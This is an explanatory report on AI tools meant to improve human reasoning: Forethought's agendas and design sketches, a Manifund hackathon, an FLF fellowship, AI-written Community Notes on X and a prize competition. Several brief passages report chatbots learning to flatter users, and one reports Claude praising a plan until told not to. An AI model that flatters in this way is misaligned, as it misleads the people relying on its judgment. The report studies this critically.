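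Cosmos doesn't report how many sound papers it flagged, and that number matters just as much for Lukianoff's plan. Suppose 10% of 100,000 papers are seriously flawed, and a tool catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 9,000 flawed papers and 9,000 sound ones. Someone would have to sort them, and nothing discourages false alarms in a system whose only job is to find faults. QURI's RoastMyPost had this problem on a much smaller scale.

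In *Lukianoff's Blind Spot*, Gibb objects that Lukianoff has not tested his own assumption that open criticism corrects itself once it has the right institutions. Gibb thinks the underlying problem is government funding of universities, and that the Reality Test Project would be "just another institution waiting to be captured". Lukianoff proposes competing systems to prevent such capture. They are a partial answer, but a weaker safeguard if they all run on the same few LLMs.

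### Who should judge what is true

People who fear catastrophe from advanced AI fund some of the same kinds of tools. Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* describes the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. The fund counts "collective intelligence enhancement" as work to prevent human extinction. It has a separate track for projects that protect freedom, including freedom of speech, so a FIRE grantee could plausibly apply.

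The two sides would still judge the same tool differently. The Future of Life Foundation or Forethought would consider a tool successful if it helped leaders understand what is happening and avoid a disastrous mistake, even if only a few hundred people used it. FIRE would consider a tool a failure if it gave officials excellent answers while everyone else stopped arguing. OpenAI's grantees asked whether people from opposing groups supported the outcome and thought the process was fair. A policy can meet this third standard and still rest on a factual mistake that all the groups share.

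The sharpest disagreement is about labels. Forethought favors warning labels for speakers with bad records. FIRE fears a "shadow censor" in which hidden ranking rules hold back dissent, and Lukianoff expects future censors to present their work as safety or risk management. A visible label that anyone can challenge is different from a hidden filter, but the same labels would become a hidden filter if a search engine or chatbot used them to decide what people see. FIRE isn't against ratings as such, since one of its grants went to a public ranking of AI models on intellectual honesty.

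FIRE's approach also assumes that people will use a tool that tells them they might be wrong. On the UnPopulist panel, Clay Shirky of New York University doubted that people are such rational truth-seekers. He said that developers trained chatbots on which answers people preferred, and the chatbots learned to flatter. If he is right, a tool like Consider will mostly attract people who already enjoy having their views challenged.

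Lukianoff describes the Reality Test Project as the work of several generations, a reasonable timescale for correcting errors in scholarship. But the groups worried about AI expect irreversible decisions within a few years, and open criticism may be too slow to catch mistakes in those decisions.

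## Published agendas and design sketches, from 2024

Researchers who expect irreversible decisions about AI within a few years want better reasoning tools by then. They can't build all of these tools themselves, and many have no obvious customer, so since 2024 they have published lists of tools worth building, hoping that engineers and founders elsewhere will build them. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that one team can start on a useful tool without anyone's agreement, whereas slowing AI down usually requires many competitors to agree.

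### Finnveden's two lists

Finnveden (2024) published the first list, *Project ideas*, in January. He worried that AI would create dangerous technologies before it could give good advice about them. Developers have much less feedback for training AI to give policy advice than to do engineering, because it is soon clear whether a machine works but may never be clear whether advice was right. He wanted people to speed up progress in AI's ability to give advice relative to its other abilities.

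He also thought early work could have lasting effects. An institution needs years to earn a reputation, and people may accept a method more readily before they know its conclusions. For example, two rival parties might agree today to let an AI system review their budgets, but once it had criticized one party's budget, that party would have a reason to call it biased.

Much of Finnveden's list concerned institutions. He proposed a nonpartisan government agency, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress independent analysis. The agency would use AI to advise on policy. He also wanted an organization that would cover many subjects the way GiveWell covers charities, by publishing thorough research that outsiders can check. His ideas for new laws included requiring campaign chatbots to cite sources or take the same positions with every voter, and banning companies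 from paying to change what another company's chatbot tells people.

His second list, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), followed in August and was more technical. He proposed two tests for whether a project would still matter after a few more years of AI progress. The first comes from the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods that rely on human expertise. A hand-written series of forecasting steps may be useless once a better LLM arrives, but a program that writes and resolves practice questions gets more useful as computing gets cheaper. The second test rules out anything companies have huge incentives to build, such as agents that can use ordinary websites.

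Finnveden's favorites included forecasting benchmarks, automatic question writing and "past-casting". Past-casting means testing forecasts of past events with a model trained only on text from before a certain date, so it can't have seen the answers. Researchers could then test forecasts over many years without waiting for the events. The obstacle is dating the text, since publishers often update articles without making this obvious. He also wanted AI companies to have forecasting teams, because the companies' staff will make some of the most important decisions. If people had well-calibrated beliefs about the risk of an AI takeover, he wrote, his estimate of that risk would more than halve.

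The August essay covers institutions and laws much less. Finnveden explained that this was an accident of how he came to write it and didn't mean he thought them less important. He had also become more demanding about tools. In January he had cited Ought's work as an example of a useful tool for researchers. In August he said that automating highly structured literature reviews, such as those combining randomized medical trials, was not ambitious enough, because a tool could do this perfectly without speeding up strategic thinking much. Elicit's best-known workflow is close to this kind of review.

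### From understanding a danger to acting on it

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, broadened the agenda in March 2025. Finnveden had concentrated on helping people know what is true. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt added tools that help rivals agree on a response, such as automated negotiators and systems that check whether each side is keeping a treaty. They also added tools that reduce dangers directly, for instance by automating AI safety research, protecting AI models from theft or detecting new viruses early.

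They described several ways to help without building a whole product, such as collecting examples of bad decisions to train an AI adviser, writing a benchmark for negotiation, or persuading AI companies to reserve computing power for safety research. They recommended that about 30% of people working on existential risk focus on such applications immediately, and thought that more than half might eventually do so.

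Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt did not discuss the laws and government agencies that Finnveden discussed, and they were less strict about how long a project should stay useful. They thought a scaffold could be worth building even if the next generation of LLMs made it obsolete, provided it helped during a critical period. That is true in principle, but nobody knows in advance which months will be critical, so a durable project is usually the safer choice.

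A community organizer who reread the text repeatedly wrote *Expanding EA's AI builder community* and now recruits builders full time. Fellowships and competitions have since used lists like these to find builders, and Coefficient Giving included a list of tools in its own call for proposals.

### Nineteen tools in five groups

Earlier in 2025, most of the suggested tools were described in a sentence or two in a table. The later design sketches give each tool its own section, usually with a drawing of the interface, an outline of the steps the tool performs, the main obstacles and some first projects. The first set, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), appeared on 25 December and covered collective epistemics. By February 2026, Forethought had published an overview of 19 tools.

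| Group | Tools |
|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Community notes for everything; rhetoric highlighting; reliability tracking; tests of AI systems' honesty and bias; provenance tracing |
| Angels-on-the-shoulder (personal aids to better decisions) | Recommendations that users would endorse later; personalised learning; deep briefing; reflection coaching; "guardian angels" that warn of likely regrets |
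| Strategic awareness | Ambient superforecasting; scenario planning; automated analysis of public information about what powerful actors are doing |
| Coordination | Fast facilitation; automated negotiation; introductions between people who should know each other |
| Assurance and privacy | Cheap arbitration; confidential monitoring and verification; ways to hold institutions to account without exposing secrets |

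The personal aids are the largest addition. The overview leaves out the tools that directly reduce a danger, such as automated AI safety research and early detection of viruses, and it doesn't rank the 19 tools. Builders can learn more about how a tool might work from the sketches than from the earlier lists, but the earlier lists give more guidance on choosing between projects.

### Community notes for everything

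Forethought proposes extending X's system of notes on posts to the whole internet. On X, users can write a note that corrects a post or adds context. The note appears with the post if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots began writing some of these notes in 2025, though people still decide which ones appear.

The system would take in a page's text, where the page appears, and readers' ratings of earlier notes. An AI would decide whether the page needed a note, write a short one, and link it to a longer report with sources. A classifier would then predict whether a large majority of that site's readers would find the note helpful. If it predicted they would, the browser would display the note immediately, and readers' actual ratings would later confirm or correct the prediction.

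Checking a tweet would take about 1,000 tokens and cost 1 to 10 cents, according to a guess in the sketch. Someone who read 200 posts a day would pay $2 to $20 daily for private notes. If 10,000 readers of a post shared one note, each would pay at most a thousandth of a cent. The tool therefore suits popular content much better than obscure pages.

Predicting readers' reactions is probably the hardest technical problem, though images and video would cost more. X's notes are credible because people who usually disagree have approved them, although a note that nearly everyone finds helpful can still be wrong. Predicting the ratings lets a note appear before a false claim spreads, but readers have to trust a classifier until the actual ratings come in. A classifier trained on X's users may also misjudge the readers of a local newspaper or a medical forum.

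Forethought suggests starting with better note-writing bots for X, then finding other platforms that want a similar system. X's notes are already a working version of this system for one site. OpenEvidence, the browser extension with a Cosmos grant, does something similar but without X's vote across political camps.

### Reliability tracking

A reliability tracker would rate people and organizations on their past statements. It would sample a dated archive of their public statements and sort the sample into factual claims, predictions and promises. An LLM would compare the claims with primary sources and the predictions with what happened, and check whether the promises were kept on time. The tool would then rate each type of statement separately. It might show that a chief executive is accurate about past sales but regularly promises products sooner than the company delivers them.

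Vague statements are hard to score. Suppose the executive says that driverless taxis will be "everywhere soon". The sketch tentatively suggests averaging over the plausible meanings. If there is a 60% chance that the executive meant most large cities within two years, which turned out false, and a 40% chance that they meant a few cities, which turned out true, the statement scores 0.4. Someone still has to choose those percentages, and the executive's critics and admirers will choose different ones.

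Controversial subjects are harder still, because people disagree about which sources settle a question. Forethought suggests letting users pick the sources they trust, or marking a statement as controversial. Letting users pick their sources would make the tool more acceptable but could defeat its purpose, which is to discourage dishonesty. If each side checks its own politicians against its own sources, a politician can mislead their supporters and still keep a good rating with them.

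Ratings also need a lot of data. If 80 of 100 sampled claims are true, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With only 25 claims on a topic, it is about 16 points, so the tool often couldn't distinguish a speaker whose claims are true 80% of the time from one whose claims are true 70% of the time. The sketch's estimated cost of assessing one person ranges from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on the depth of the analysis.

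Speakers could improve their ratings by saying only dull, safe things or by deleting old mistakes. Forethought proposes recording who makes interesting claims and who deletes their claims. People with bad ratings might also sue, and Forethought hopes that publishing the full method would help protect the tool's owners.

Forethought suggests first automating the checking of single statements and improving it until critical readers trust the results. The builder would then choose a small group of keen users, such as people who follow technology pundits closely or investors who want to know which companies exaggerate. Forethought reports that early prototypes exist. Metaculus already keeps such records for forecasters on its own site, where question writers remove the vagueness in advance. QURI's RoastMyPost checks the claims in a document but doesn't combine the results into a record for the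 author.

### Ambient superforecasting

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on strategic awareness, describes a tool that would make getting a forecast as easy as getting a search result. A user might ask, "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" That question is too vague for anyone to score an answer, so the tool would first suggest precise versions, such as whether a British company will have one of the ten best models on a named benchmark, or how much investors will put into British AI companies. The answers could suggest opposite conclusions about UK AI.

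For each version, a specialized forecaster would find a base rate, search the news and produce a probability or a range, much as existing AI forecasters do. It might also read the user's private data. The tool would then summarize the results and explain how the precise questions might differ from what the user wanted to know.

The hardest problem is knowing when to trust an LLM's forecast. LLMs often fail to recognize that a question is unlike those they have handled before, and many of the most important questions have few precedents. Scored forecasts can teach a system a lot about events in the next few months but not about events decades away.

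In the August 2024 essay on Forethought's site, Finnveden proposed experimenting with forecasts of 1 to 12 months. Researchers would find out which kinds of argument, such as historical analogy, tend to produce accurate forecasts, and train AI to favor them on longer-range questions. They would also have a hostile team make an AI's advice subtly misleading and see whether users noticed. If users missed it on questions that resolve within a year, they would have little reason to trust the AI about 2050. If they noticed, that would be weaker evidence that they could trust it, because an argument that works well over a year may work badly over 20.

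A first version could be a simple forecaster with a good interface, or just the part that finds where a precise question fails to capture what the user meant. Of the four sketches, this one is closest to existing products, such as Metaculus's Autocast and FutureSearch's forecasting service. Their accuracy on short-term questions is no longer the main obstacle, but people still have to turn their worries into good questions and judge whether a forecast about something unprecedented is informative.

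### Deep briefing

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), on personal aids, describes a deep briefing system that would prepare someone for a decision as a well-informed chief of staff might. The system would first ask what the decision is and what matters to the user, then read the user's email and other documents and do some preliminary research.

Next the system looks for similar past cases, works out who will care about the decision's result and how much power they have, and considers what could go wrong. It also generates options, looks for their weak points and revises them. The user gets a short brief that compares the best options and marks uncertain points. They can open any section for more detail, or change an assumption and rerun the analysis.

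If the head of a charity were deciding whether to open an office in a second city, an ordinary chatbot could list the usual pros and cons. A deep briefing might also include an old email in which a major donor objected to expansion, the fact that two key staff members plan to leave, and a proposal for a six-month trial.

Forethought says the main difficulties are getting all the relevant context into the system and analysing unusual situations reliably. The context problem seems harder because much of what matters in an organization is never written down. A charity's head may know that a donor has changed their mind since sending an email, but the system would have only the email. An experienced user can easily correct that mistake, but will find it harder to spot a consideration that neither they nor the system thought of, which is the kind they most need help with.

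A team could start by building a tool that reads the team's own documents and messages and writes a brief before each meeting. It could also start with a consumer tool for decisions such as buying a second-hand car, which many people face and care about enough to read a brief. Elicit's Research Agent does part of this work for research questions.

### Which tools are worth hurrying

Together, the agendas suggest working on tools that matter a great deal, that companies won't soon build anyway, and that early work can shape. A nonprofit's work can be worthwhile even if a company would eventually build the same tool. Forethought accepts that businesses will eventually build most valuable applications, but estimates that outsiders could bring neglected ones forward by many months or even years, compared with only weeks or months for fashionable ones.

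Building a tool slightly sooner could matter because AI is changing so fast. If cheap, highly persuasive bots arrive in March, a tool that detects manipulation will do much more good in February than in April.

Reliability tracking for politicians and technology executives is a good test of this argument. It matters if Forethought is right that it would make speakers more honest. Companies have little reason to build it, since it would attract lawsuits and few readers would pay, though they may well build a version for investors without help because traders would pay for it. Early effort could also influence how tracking is done, because rival parties may accept a method before they see their own ratings. That chance would disappear soon after the first ratings came out.

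A nonprofit might deliver it seven months sooner than a company would. Suppose the nonprofit starts in January 2027, spends six months on the software and needs another 18 months to earn a reputation for fairness. People would trust its ratings by January 2029. Suppose a company would otherwise start a year later, when better AI can write the software in one month, and would also need 18 months to earn trust. It would be ready in August 2029. These dates are guesses, but they show how much the argument depends on the time needed to earn trust. If the whole two-year job were programming, and better AI cut it to two months, the company would finish in March 2028, ten months before the nonprofit.

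If a decision that the tool could improve is equally likely to come in any month of the next five years, there is a 12% chance that it comes in those seven months. If the project has a one-in-four chance of succeeding, the figure drops to 3%, and the ratings would still have to change the decision. That could justify a small team if the decision affected human survival, but it is a weak reason to move 30% of a field into such work. The case is stronger if a successful tool attracts imitators or keeps improving because of its early start, and weaker if the nonprofit merely discourages a company that would have done the same job, which Forethought acknowledges is possible.

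By the same reasoning, nonprofits have less reason to work on making AI forecasters more accurate. Several startups already compete on accuracy, and even a hobbyist has beaten them. A nonprofit would probably do more good by writing better questions for officials or testing long-range forecasts.

### Objections and replies

One reader, commenting on *AI tools for existential security*, thought that closer to 5% than 30% of the field should focus on these tools. The reader expected the market to supply most tools for forecasting and coordination, because politicians and businesses already want better predictions and companies would pay for help in negotiating mergers. The reader thought outsiders should concentrate on automating AI safety research. A coauthor replied that even a short acceleration could be valuable, and that the most useful versions might not be the most profitable. The coauthor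 added that the market argument also applies to automated safety research, since whoever is winning the AI race will want it too.

General chatbots could also take over the work of these tools. Forethought answers that a dedicated tool could have a better interface, learn from expert coaches and analysts, and measure whether users still approve of its advice weeks later. Competition might also push chatbot companies to improve. But Forethought concedes that dedicated tools may be no better than chatbots, in which case the best strategy would be to influence the chatbot companies. This is discouraging for anyone planning a startup, and it favors work that chatbot makers can use, such as tests and training data, over separate apps.

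*Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) invited readers to point out problems, and the longest discussion was about distribution. One commenter said that people had built tools for annotating any web page many times, such as Hypothes.is, and that hardly any browser extensions become popular. Even ad blockers, which appeal to almost everyone, reach only about 30% of internet users. Another reader, who was already building a Chrome extension for community notes, suggested starting with the top 20 posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, so that early users would see each other's notes. A third proposed putting the tools inside AI assistants such as Claude.

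Forethought had expected some of this. It suggests building the tools into platforms people already use, or selling them to experts whose work benefits others. Few people look at data from weather satellites, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from the forecasts. Relying on a few expert users seems right for reliability tracking, where a few hundred journalists could make a bad record embarrassing. It works less well for personal aids, which help only the people who use them.

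The same tools could help people manipulate others. A forecasting tool that helps a government prevent a crisis could also help a conspirator decide when to cause one. Forethought also worries that if more computing power keeps improving foresight, the richest users will outmanoeuvre everyone else. Its best guess is that the tools will do more good than harm, especially if many people have them, but it says people should revisit this judgment. Wide access may not be enough if a hedge fund can spend a thousand times more on each question than a citizens' group.

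Many people don't want software to correct them. One reader responding to *Forethought on AI for wisdom* called the personal aids "AI nag-ware", preferred talking to people they trusted, and disliked the thought of Microsoft or Sam Altman controlling a digital conscience. They were still open to trying the aids, because they had come to use other technologies they hated at first.

Forethought accepts that a guardian angel would be annoying unless it was very reliable. It suggests presenting it as a way to catch silly mistakes, and starting with users who badly want one, such as finance firms trying to avoid costly errors. One suggested product is an email plug-in that flags an angry message and offers to delay it. This could help with mistakes people already know they make, but it does little for people who are confident they are right. Forethought admits that those who would gain most from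 help with reflection may be the least likely to use it, and is especially concerned that they may include leaders in governments and AI companies, whose decisions the tools were supposed to improve.

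## Fellowships, hackathons and prize competitions, from 2025

In early 2025, Manifund and Elicit brought about 40 people to Mox, a San Francisco workspace, for an eight-hour hackathon to build AI tools for epistemics, according to Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had written some of the published agendas for such tools, helped prepare a list of ideas. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) then ran a twelve-week fellowship that summer and a prize competition in 2026.

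### Nine projects in eight hours

Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit told the participants that building software had become so easy that they could paste a description into Cursor, an AI code editor, tell it to continue a few times and have a working demo. He thought the hard part was finding out whether a tool improved anyone's thinking or was just fun to use. Austin Chen of Manifund had argued for running a hackathon before any grants program or fellowship, because people take more risks when a project doesn't have to last beyond the day.

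The judges saw nine projects, and three of them split $10,000. One winner, Symphronesis, highlights passages in a LessWrong post that commenters dispute and links them to the comments. Another looks for errors in scientific papers serious enough to justify a retraction. Chen was impressed that its builders, Panda Smith and Charlie George, ran it on 100 papers instead of showing one or two flattering examples.

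The third winner, Squaretable, helps people make decisions. An LLM suggests options and the factors that matter, gives each factor a weight and scores each option on it. Ordinary code then adds up the weighted scores. Suppose someone is choosing a venue, with a weight of 3 on cost and 2 on location. Venue A scores 8 for cost and 4 for location, and venue B scores 5 and 9, so B wins by 33 to 32. If the weight on cost rises to 3.5, A wins by 36 to 35.5. A visible table lets the user notice that a small change in a weight can change the result, but the numbers still have to be sensible, and Squaretable's builder didn't seem to think the LLM's were very good.

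Two entries were meant to make forecasting part of everyday work. Question Generator, a browser extension, suggests forecasting questions about the news page a person is reading and offers to post them on Manifold. Chen liked the format but wasn't sure the questions were any good. Raymond Arnold's Thought Logger records what he types. For the hackathon, he wrote a prompt that has a language model infer his goals from the last two days of typing and suggest predictions that would test his plans. For example, it might suggest predicting that at least three users will tell him within two months, without being asked, that his product helped them. Arnold copies the good ones into Fatebook, which keeps track of personal predictions. This makes it less tedious to turn a vague plan into something that can be scored, but it requires people to let software record nearly everything they type.

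Evan Hadfield's entry on group opinion, Artificial Collective Intelligence, works like Polis but adds LLM participants with a range of views, who propose statements and vote on them. Chen considered it the most ambitious project, though it had no working demo on the day. Simulated voters might help an organizer find gaps in a list of starting statements before a real consultation. They are a poor substitute for the consultation itself, because an LLM may get people's views wrong in ways that only those people would notice.

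Nobody built an automated negotiator, but Tilman Bayer worked on the related problem of finding "double cruxes", questions whose answers would change both people's minds in a disagreement. If one person supports a road charge only because she expects it to cut traffic, and another opposes it only because he expects it won't, their double crux is whether it would cut traffic. Finding it lets them stop arguing about everything else. Bayer asked an LLM to find double cruxes in a long-running New York Times column in which a conservative and a liberal journalist debate the week's politics. He read the results informally and thought they held up well, but his reading can't establish whether either journalist would have changed position.

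The simplest entry was a set of standing instructions that made GPT-4.5, then a new OpenAI model, argue with its user. Oliver Habryka wrote the instructions and found them far from perfect but better than his earlier attempts to argue with LLMs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* described a similar experience with Claude, which in its normal mode praised the commenter's plan for a section of a paper and filled it in. When told not to flatter, Claude suggested changes that led the commenter to write the section differently.

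Several teams put demos online and two published their code, so others could continue their work. Manifund itself listed an "unclear path to deployment" among the event's weaknesses. The organizers had hoped for 15 to 20 entries and for people from outside their circle, but two of the three prizes went to teams from Elicit, the co-host. The organizers also worried that judging short demos in front of an audience rewards showmanship. The event probably did more to introduce people than to produce tools, which is a reasonable result for $10,000 in prizes.

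### The fellowship

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) designed its fellowship as a cross between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. FLF expected better reasoning tools to matter whether AI becomes powerful suddenly or gradually, and whether the danger is one disaster or a slow loss of human influence. But it thought many people who might build such tools had never had time to take the idea seriously.

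The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) offered a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 for its AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship, which ran for twelve weeks from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Even the lowest stipend was two and a half times the usual maximum for a Cosmos truth-seeking grant, which covers about the same length of time, so fellows could afford to work full time. They also got a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and advice from people in related fields. At the end, they presented roadmaps and prototypes to possible funders, including FLF, which hoped that some projects would become new organizations. FLF staff later helped write Forethought's design sketches.

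According to secondhand accounts, the cohort had 30 fellows and more than 25 projects. Both numbers are less certain than the dates and stipends, because FLF published its announcements before choosing any fellows and included neither number in them.

### A bot that writes Community Notes

The best-documented FLF-funded project is a bot that writes Community Notes, the fact checks that appear under posts on X. Its creator, Young, writes in *World's First AI Community Note* that he doubts he would have done the work without FLF and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. He adds that much of FLF's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

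X sends the bot a post after enough users have asked for a note on it. Perplexity, an AI search service, looks for relevant articles and summarizes them with citations. Claude Sonnet 4 then decides whether the post needs correcting and, if so, drafts a note of under 280 characters. LLMs often invent web addresses, so the program opens the page cited in the note and checks that the page's text supports the note. Finally, it discards the note if the post was sarcastic, if the correction is trivial, or if the note says that something didn't happen.

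The last rule is there because the bot sees only a few search results, and an event they don't mention may still have happened. Young also instructs the bot to add facts without calling the post false. One post claimed that the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh had the most factories in the country, with 15.91% of the total. The sample answer in the instructions links to an official survey that ranks the state fourth, with 8.51%.

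Human raters then vote on the note, as on any other. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study from an American think tank, explains how X's algorithm tests for agreement across political lines. It infers each rater's position from their past ratings and, in simplified form, predicts a rating as:

baseline + h + (s × r)

Here h is how helpful the note is to people in general, s is its political slant and r is the rater's position. Suppose the baseline is 0.2, r is either +1 or −1, and raters give 1 to a note they find helpful and 0 to one they don't. If one side always gives a note 1 and the other always gives it 0, the equations 0.2 + h + s = 1 and 0.2 + h − s = 0 give h = 0.3 and s = 0.5. If both sides give another note 0.8 on average, h is 0.6 and s is 0. The second note gets a much higher h, and would even if 90% of the first note's raters came from the side that likes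 it, which would raise its average rating to 0.9.

Young reported that his bot's notes received more than 700,000 views in three weeks, though this figure doesn't measure how many readers changed their minds. He called the bot mediocre, and X limited how often it could post because the bot had not yet written many good notes.

### Was it the first?

Young claims that his bot wrote the first AI note that the public approved, and that a lead engineer at X credited him with this. His claim fits the known dates. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* quotes X's plan to admit the first AI writers in July 2025. The R Street Institute's analysis of X's public data shows notes from these accounts starting in September, with only 93 that month. Monthly totals don't show which note was approved first, so the claim depends mostly on the engineer, who was in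 a good position to know.

However, the claim is only about X's official program for AI writers. Other automated accounts had been writing notes for years. Fortune (2025) describes a bot-like account that warned about cryptocurrency scams and submitted more than 43,000 notes between 2021 and March 2025. About 1,300 of them (3.1%) went live. The account may have filled in a template without using an LLM, in which case Young's bot could be the first AI writer in the modern sense. The safest description is "the first approved note from X's AI writer program".

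### What happened to AI-written notes

AI writers have since become a major part of Community Notes. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* found that eight official AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes the public saw in the first three weeks of May 2026.

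The R Street study covers September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X displayed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. Most notes by either group never get a verdict, because too few people rate them or only one side likes them. Among notes that got a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

These figures imply that about 20% of AI notes got a verdict (18.0 / 0.888), compared with 13% of human notes (8.9 / 0.685). The AI accounts' advantage therefore comes partly from having more of their notes rated helpful once there is a verdict, and somewhat more from getting a verdict more often. It may also reflect a difference in the work, because AI accounts can only write notes on posts they consider misleading, while about 18% of human notes explain that a post is not misleading. The best human writers also do far better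 than the average. In *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, Mantzarlis (2025) counted notes from that autumn. The leading AI account ranked first because it wrote more notes. It had 174 helpful notes out of 1,143 (15%), while the person in second place had 105 out of 443 (24%).

Young hoped that AI would get notes to readers faster. After submission, AI and human notes have similar median waits for a verdict, at 6.0 and 6.3 hours, so any time saved has to come from writing notes sooner. The shortage of raters matters more. X needs 304 ratings for every AI note it displays and 908 for every human one, which suggests that AI notes are a good use of raters' time, as long as there are enough raters to keep up with the bots.

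Some AI notes are badly wrong. One bot drafted a note saying that a video of crowds at a Boston protest in October 2025 was really from 2017. The voting system worked as intended, and X never approved the note, but contributors can see drafts. Screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The bot eventually corrected itself. Indicator also raises the concern that a few hobbyists and researchers now control much of a system meant to represent a community, and that their bots' settings influence which languages and topics get notes.

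X doesn't identify the people behind the AI accounts, which go by names such as Zesty Walnut Grackle, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Young's bot is still active in December 2026. Young wanted to raise money for an organization that would improve the bot and persuade other platforms to adopt X's algorithm. X may already have taken part of the market for such a bot. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that in 2026 X began testing its own feature, which drafts a note when a human contributor asks for one.

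### The Epistemic Case Study Competition

FLF's next program paid for results instead of time. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* (4 June 2026), Sourbut and Jacobson announced about $200,000 in prizes for the best ways to use AI to investigate a difficult question and record the findings. Entries were due on 19 July. FLF believes careful investigations are rare mainly because they take so much diligence, which AI can supply. Existing AI research tools mostly produce a report for one user, but FLF wanted knowledge bases that other people could check, combine and extend.

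It chose three test cases that are difficult in different ways. The first, the origin of COVID-19, is contested. In early 2024 Saar Wilf, founder of Rootclaim, which uses probability to analyse disputed questions, debated the question with Peter Miller for more than 15 hours, with $100,000 at stake. Both expert judges firmly concluded that the virus had spread naturally from animals. Yet across six separate Bayesian analyses of the same evidence, the highest odds were about 10²³ times the lowest.

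Disagreements that might each look manageable can combine to produce such a gap. A Bayesian analysis starts with the odds of a hypothesis and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. If two analysts' factors differ by a multiple of 200 in the same direction for each of ten pieces of evidence, those differences alone multiply to 200¹⁰, or about 10²³. A tool that displayed all the factors side by side would show readers which ones to argue about, and whether an analyst had counted the same evidence twice.

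The debate is also a good test because it left a long public record that is hard to use. Rootclaim thinks it lost partly because the format favoured whoever had memorized more. A well-organized knowledge base would have made the contest fairer if that is true, and would help show why Rootclaim lost if it isn't.

The second case, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that destroys the Earth, is essentially settled. The challenge is to show what the reassuring answer depends on. One argument is that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years. But a black hole made that way might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Physicists reply that very dense stars would have stopped the fast ones, and those stars still exist. A reader who sees only the cosmic-ray argument might be reassured for the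 wrong reason.

The third case is whether eggs are healthy. The difficulty is deciding what to ask, since the answer may depend on who eats them, how many they eat and what they would eat instead. FLF picked this case because many everyday questions are equally vague.

The Future of Life Foundation divided the work into three layers: ingestion (turning disorganized sources into usable material), structure (recording who made each claim and what supports or counts against it), and assessment (working out what to believe or investigate next). An entry could be a written specification, a working prototype or a mixture, and could improve just one component. Written discussion was supposed to stay within ten pages, though worked examples could be longer. Code had to be either short and readable or installable with close to a single click.

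The judges would ask whether an entry helped someone reason about the case, whether it worked on other subjects, whether it would improve as AI did, and whether several teams could build on each other's work. They also planned to try entries on difficult cases that weren't in the announcement. Otherwise, a team could write a good account of COVID-19 by hand and present it as the product of a general method.

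Prizes ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, and FLF preferred to award a few large ones. The budget would cover four top prizes or 40 of the smallest. FLF estimated a 75% chance that a $50,000 winner would be offered further paid work, and it planned to use good entries in its own spending decisions. As of December 2026, FLF does not appear to have announced winners or published the judges' findings.

A prize shifts risk from the funder to the builder. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50,000 would average $5,000 but most likely get nothing, while FLF's fellows were guaranteed at least $25,000. Prizes therefore suit people who already have savings, a salary or a half-built tool. Entrants also had only 45 days between the announcement and the deadline. One commenter, who had experience researching facts with LLMs and was considering taking time off to enter, said July was too soon.

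### How much has survived

None of the nine hackathon projects is known to have become an organization or built a regular audience. That isn't surprising after a day's work, and their makers may still be using them. The competition can't be assessed until FLF announces results. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter in early 2026, people were continuing several of the 2025 fellowship projects, in several cases with FLF's support.

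The table gives a rough estimate of what the fellowship paid in stipends for each project that continued, assuming 30 fellows and taking "several" to mean three to eight.

| Estimate | Total stipends | Continuing projects | Stipends per continuing project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 × $25,000 = $750,000 | 8 | About $94,000 |
| Middle | 30 × $37,500 = $1,125,000 | 5 | $225,000 |
| High | 30 × $50,000 = $1,500,000 | 3 | $500,000 |

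The actual cost was higher, since these sums exclude the office, the staff and any later grants. Some projects may also have stopped since early 2026, which would raise the cost per surviving project further, and some of the survivors might have existed without FLF. On the other hand, a fellow whose project ended may have taken its best ideas to another job. The middle figure is a little more than twice the $100,000 that Surplus, the new incubator, invests in each company.

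Survival is a weak measure. A project can continue for years on FLF's money without any outside users, and Young's bot reached hundreds of thousands of views before it had an organization.

### Small bets and later funding

The organizers argue that funding many small projects is worthwhile because a few successes can justify the cost of all the failures. In its review of the hackathon, Manifund suggested that the quality of the best projects may matter more than the average. Nobody can reliably pick the best in advance, so it makes sense to try many cheaply, especially now that an LLM can write most of a prototype.

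Fellows with promising prototypes may struggle to find a salary soon after the fellowship ends, because few funders cover this field, as QURI found when it tried to raise money. FLF's support for its own fellows helps, but it leaves them dependent on one foundation's opinion of their work. The field is also small enough that the same people are involved in several programs. Chen and Stuhlmüller, who organized the hackathon, also advised on the competition.

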